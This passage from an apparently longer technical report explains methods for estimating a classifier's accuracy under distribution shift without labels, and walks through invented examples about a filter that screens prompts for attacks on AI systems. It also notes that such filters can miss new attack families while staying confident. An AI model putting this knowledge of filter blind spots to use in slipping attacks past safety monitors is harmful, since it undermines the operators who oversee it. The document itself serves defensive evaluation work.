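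A model that is poorly calibrated in a new setting may still be useful there after a partial update. Riley and colleagues describe a model of breast cancer deaths tested in eight countries. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, had a prediction interval of 0.41 to 1.58. When the researchers re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08.

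Such a correction estimates only a few numbers, so it needs much less data than measuring the accuracy of every bin. It still needs enough cases of the rarer class. Riley and colleagues cite a proposal that checking calibration takes at least 200 patients with the outcome. For a filter at a site where 1% of prompts are malicious, that would mean labelling about 20,000 random prompts.

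## Estimating accuracy in a new setting without labels

Labels are usually the expensive part of testing a classifier at a new site. Unlabelled inputs are often free, because the operator already has the site's emails or chats. Yu and colleagues call estimating accuracy from unlabelled inputs "performance prediction", to distinguish it from testing, which needs labels. If performance prediction were reliable, a developer could check a classifier at hundreds of sites for almost nothing. But it works well for some shifts and badly for others, and the developer can't tell from the unlabelled inputs alone which kind a site has.

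### Three estimates from confidence scores

In this invented example, a filter gets 8 of 10 labelled prompts right in its original setting. A new site supplies 10 prompts without labels. The filter's confidence scores, in order, are:

| Setting | Confidence scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 of 10 right | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.89 |
| New, no labels | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.82 |

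The simplest method uses the filter's average confidence in the new setting, 82%, as the estimate of its accuracy there. This estimate is right only if the filter is calibrated in the new setting. The filter is already overconfident in its original setting, where its average confidence is 89% and its accuracy is 80%, so 82% is probably too high.

The difference of confidences corrects for that. It assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as average confidence does:

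$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{new}} = \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - \big(\text{conf}_{\text{old}} - \text{conf}_{\text{new}}\big)$$

Subtracting the fall in confidence from the original accuracy gives an estimate of 80 − (89 − 82) = 73%. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) also offers a version for developers who have several labelled shifted sets, which uses a regression to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. If accuracy on those sets typically fell 1.5 points for every point that confidence fell, the estimate would be 80 − 1.5 × 7 = 69.5%.

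The third method, average thresholded confidence, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled data from the original setting, here 20%.
2. Find the threshold that the same share of confidence scores fall below. Two of the ten original scores are below 0.80, so 0.80 will do. The two wrong answers needn't be the two below the threshold.
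3. In the new setting, take the share of scores above that threshold as the estimate of accuracy. Six of the ten are above 0.80, so the estimate is 60%.

The same twenty scores therefore give estimates of 82%, 73% and 60%. Ten prompts per setting keep the arithmetic short, but a real estimate needs hundreds. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the third estimate, because it keeps the scores in the same order and the threshold moves with them.

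### How far off the estimates are

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 kinds of ImageNet classifier on six natural shifts. Estimates that assumed accuracy would stay the same were off by 23 points on average. The error was 9.2 points using average confidence, 7.2 using the difference of confidences, and 5.0 using that difference with a regression fitted on synthetic shifts. On ImageNet-A, which was built from one classifier's errors, even the regression version was off by 39 points.

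Garg and colleagues compared all three methods on images and text, after temperature scaling on the original data. The table gives average errors in percentage points for some of their datasets. The last column shows how many randomly chosen labeled examples from the new setting would estimate accuracy as well as the threshold method, if true accuracy were 85%. This conversion uses the fact that a score from such a sample is off by about 0.8 standard errors on average.

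| Data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 310 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 2.2 | 170 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 110 |
| Toxic comments | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.1 | 16 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.0 | 52 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 25.7 | 14.5 | 4 |
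| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 20.1 | 2 |

The threshold method is the best of the three in every row, and for reviews it replaces a few hundred labels. In the last two rows, the classes contain subtypes missing from the training data, as when a classifier must recognise dog breeds it has never seen. There, the unlabelled images give about as much information as a handful of labels.

For a prompt filter, a new family of attacks is this kind of shift. In the experiment by Majhi and colleagues described earlier, the pipeline passed 72% of unseen attacks as benign with at least 65% confidence. A two-class classifier is always at least 50% confident in its answer, so average confidence across all the unseen attacks must have been at least 61%, although the filter caught at most 28% of them.

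Newer estimators have reduced the errors but not eliminated them. *ALSA* (2025) reports that its method's estimates were within 10 points of the true accuracy on every dataset tested, while each competing method was off by more than that on at least one. It also states that no method can be correct under all conditions.

How unusual the new inputs look is a poorer guide to accuracy. In Guillory and colleagues' tests, the maximum mean discrepancy predicted accuracy slightly less well than the classifier's average confidence did, and classifiers trained to tell the original inputs from the new ones did little better than assuming that accuracy hadn't changed. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that, for 50 models tested on four sets of radar images, the share of images that resembled the training data correlated significantly with accuracy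 on only one set, at about 0.3.

Such scores can even rank familiar data as more unusual than new data. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) describes a test with ordinary tweets as the familiar data and ironic tweets as the new data. A distance score computed from a language model's features should have ranked the ironic tweets as more unusual, but its AUC was 0.435, significantly worse than guessing. A linear classifier trained with labels on the same features reached 0.614, so the features did contain some information that distinguished the two groups.

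### Accuracy on the line

A different approach uses the scores of many classifiers to predict the score of one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each on held-out data from its original distribution and on a shifted set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. On many datasets the points fell almost exactly on a line:

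$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, converts a percentage into the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Like the logit, it stretches the scale near 100%. If the slope were 0.9 and the intercept −0.5, for example, classifiers that score 90%, 95% and 99% in the original setting would score 74%, 84% and 94% in the new one.

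| Original and shifted data | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and a remade test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

An R² of 1 would mean that every model was exactly on the line. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's settings, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. (The robustness measure that Taori and colleagues used is the height of a classifier above such a line.)

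Fitting the line requires labels, because someone has to score the other models on the shifted set. The line therefore helps mainly when others have already tested many classifiers in a setting whose labels the developer can't get. Each line relates accuracy in two particular settings, so it can't predict accuracy in a third. When class sizes are very unequal, accuracy may be a poor measure to plot, and *Data Curation Matters* (2025) uses macro F1 instead.

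A developer can estimate accuracy without labels by measuring how often models agree. Baek and colleagues found that when models' accuracies in the new setting follow a line against their accuracies in the original one, the share of inputs on which two neural networks agree follows a line with the same slope and intercept. The developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the two lines match almost perfectly until the data contain a shortcut. Agreement then lies above accuracy, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, and the estimate is too high. Garg and colleagues tested a cruder method, which takes the share of inputs on which two copies of a classifier disagree as the error rate. It was off by 18 percentage points on Amazon reviews and 17 on toxic comments.

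### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to the line from the start. On the WILDS tumour images, models that were 95% accurate at the original hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at the new one. The line also did not hold for some synthetic changes to CIFAR-10, most clearly for added random noise, or for wildlife photos under a different split of the original data.

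Models trained on different data may follow different lines relating accuracy on the original test set to accuracy on a new one. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on captioned photographs from the web. The web-trained models looked more robust when ImageNet was the original test set, but this reversed when the original test set was web photographs. A similar gap appeared between models trained on CIFAR-10 and models trained on ImageNet, and predicting from both original test sets at once removed most of it. Probes of different language models may need separate lines for the same reason.

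In 2022, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 image models for *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* and tested them on 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets. Plotting accuracy on the shifted dataset against accuracy on the original gave a rising line for only some pairs. In others, all the models did badly on the shifted dataset, the two accuracies showed no pattern, or models with nearly the same original accuracy had very different accuracies on the shifted dataset. Fomin's probes on four language models resemble this last case, since they scored almost the same in cross-validation but not on held-out datasets.

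Wenzel and colleagues never found that models with higher accuracy on the original dataset tended to do worse on shifted data, so they still recommended choosing the model with the highest original accuracy. Original accuracy was the best predictor of accuracy on a shifted dataset that they found using the original dataset alone. Accuracy on other labelled shifted datasets was a better predictor, which favours collecting more test sets over refining the original score.

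A year later, Teney, Lin and colleagues reported the falling line in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023). (ID and OOD mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) They retrained only the last, linear layer of networks for the tumour images, so the result is much like a linear probe. As training went on, accuracy at the original hospitals tended to rise while accuracy at the new hospital fell. The trend was faint with ordinary training and obvious in classifiers trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they kept only models trained for ten rounds and pooled all the networks in one plot, and the pattern looked like Wenzel and colleagues' again. They also found falling lines on four of five further datasets, including one of scientific abstracts.

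Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the slope of the line. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports a downward slope in experiments on coloured digits and satellite images when the data had both many wrong labels and a shortcut. On the satellite images, the line still sloped upward if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels.

A positive correlation between original and new accuracy can also hide a negative one on a large part of the new test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one had a correlation of 0.86. They then searched for the subset of new images with the lowest correlation, using some of the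 models to choose the images and others to check the result. On 55,000 of the 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60. They found a weaker reversal on about half of a set of toxic and harmless comments.

A model's overall accuracy can rise even when its accuracy on most images falls. For example, a model that gains 8 points on a quarter of the images and loses 1 point on the rest gains 1.25 points overall. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images most often misclassified, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. But the search needed labels and looked for the worst case, and patients' conditions in the subset differed only modestly from those in the full set. There may be no real hospital that resembles it. Still, the result shows that a strong overall correlation gives little assurance about accuracy at a hospital with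 a different mix of patients.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that straight-line relationships between accuracy in the original and new settings are common because most benchmarks lack shifts that would make shortcuts harmful. If so, published work contains many such lines partly because of the datasets researchers chose.

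Confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) measures a model's perplexity during training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. On familiar data, perplexity fell as F1 rose (a correlation of −0.94). On shifted data, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the worst perplexities. The paper attributes the reversal to rising confidence.

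### Identical inputs with different labels

Suppose two operators receive the same 1,000 prompts but disagree about whether a harmless question in a jailbreak template is an attack, as in the earlier example of concept shift. A filter gives both operators the same answers with the same confidence scores, but it might be 90% accurate for one and 60% for the other. Any method that uses only the prompts and the filter's outputs must give both the same estimate, so it will be at least 15 points off for one of them. The right labels could match all of the filter's answers or none of them, so without further assumptions no method can guarantee an error below 50 points.

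Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even with perfect knowledge of the original setting and of the new inputs, a method that must work for any classifier can identify accuracy only if its assumptions leave only one possible $P(y \mid x)$ in the new setting. Anyone who knew that $P(y \mid x)$ could also build the best possible classifier there, so estimating accuracy is in this sense as hard as solving the task.

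The operators don't have to disagree about labels for the problem to arise. Take an invented filter that flags every prompt containing a certain word. In its original setting, half of the prompts are malicious, and the word appears in 90% of those and in 20% of the benign ones. The filter is 85% accurate. At a new site, 27% of the prompts contain the word, and two of the shifts defined in the first section would explain this equally well:

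| Explanation | Malicious share | Accuracy | Share of flagged prompts that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: prompts with the word are malicious as often as before | 30% | 87% | 82% |
| Label shift: each class looks the same as before | 10% | 81% | 33% |

If the filter's confidence scores were calibrated in the original setting, average confidence and difference of confidences would both estimate its accuracy at the new site as 87%. That estimate would be right under covariate shift but six points too high under label shift. Collecting more unlabelled prompts would only confirm the 27%, without showing which shift had occurred.

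Each method gets around the problem by assuming something about labels that nobody has seen:

| Method | Assumption about the new setting | What labels from it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | average confidence equals accuracy | as many right answers as the confidence scores imply |
| Difference of confidences | the classifier is exactly as overconfident as before | the same gap between confidence and accuracy |
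| Confidence threshold | wrong answers are as common as scores below the old threshold | equal numbers of the two |
| Accuracy on the line | the classifier follows the same line as the models used to fit it | the accuracy that the line predicts |

Garg and colleagues show when the third assumption holds in a simple model with two features, one reliable and one a shortcut. If only the strength of the shortcut changes, the threshold method estimates accuracy correctly. If the reliable feature also becomes weaker, so that examples move closer to the boundary between the classes, the method can overestimate accuracy.

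### Checking an estimate with a few dozen labels

The operator in the first example could label 40 random prompts from the new site. Suppose the filter gets 26 of them right, its average confidence is 82%, and 16 of its scores are below 0.80. Its estimated accuracy is 65%, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

Confidence and accuracy differ by 17 points, which contradicts the assumption behind average confidence. The difference of confidences implied a gap of 9 points, which is within the margin of error. The threshold method predicted 16 wrong answers and there were 14, so the data don't rule it out either. It would take about 200 labels to distinguish the threshold method's accuracy estimate of 60% from the 73% estimated by the difference of confidences.

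A few dozen labels are enough to catch large failures of the label-free estimate, such as those on new kinds of object, but not small ones. By the sample-size formula for comparing classifiers, an operator needs about 45 labels for an 80% chance of detecting an estimate that is 20 points off, and about 710 for one that is 5 points off. Accuracy measured on the labels doesn't depend on the assumptions behind the label-free estimate, so if the two figures clearly disagree, the operator should trust the labels.

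Labeling the prompts on which the possible explanations differ most helps distinguish between those explanations. The filter that flags a single word would be right on about 35 of 40 randomly chosen prompts under covariate shift and about 32 under label shift, a difference too small to tell the two shifts apart. Among 40 flagged prompts, about 33 would be malicious under covariate shift and about 13 under label shift.

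Recall is much harder to estimate this way. If a filter's probabilities are calibrated, their sum over all prompts is the expected number of attacks, and the flagged prompts' share of that sum estimates recall. Suppose a site has 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities add up to 80 over the 100 that the filter flags. If the filter gives the other 9,900 an average probability of 0.002, they should contain about 20 attacks, and estimated recall is 80%. If the correct average is 0.01, they contain about 99 attacks, and recall is only 45%.

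Labeling 40 random prompts can't reveal that error, because a sample of 40 unflagged prompts would probably contain no attacks in either case. To measure recall, the operator still needs real attacks of the kind the site receives.
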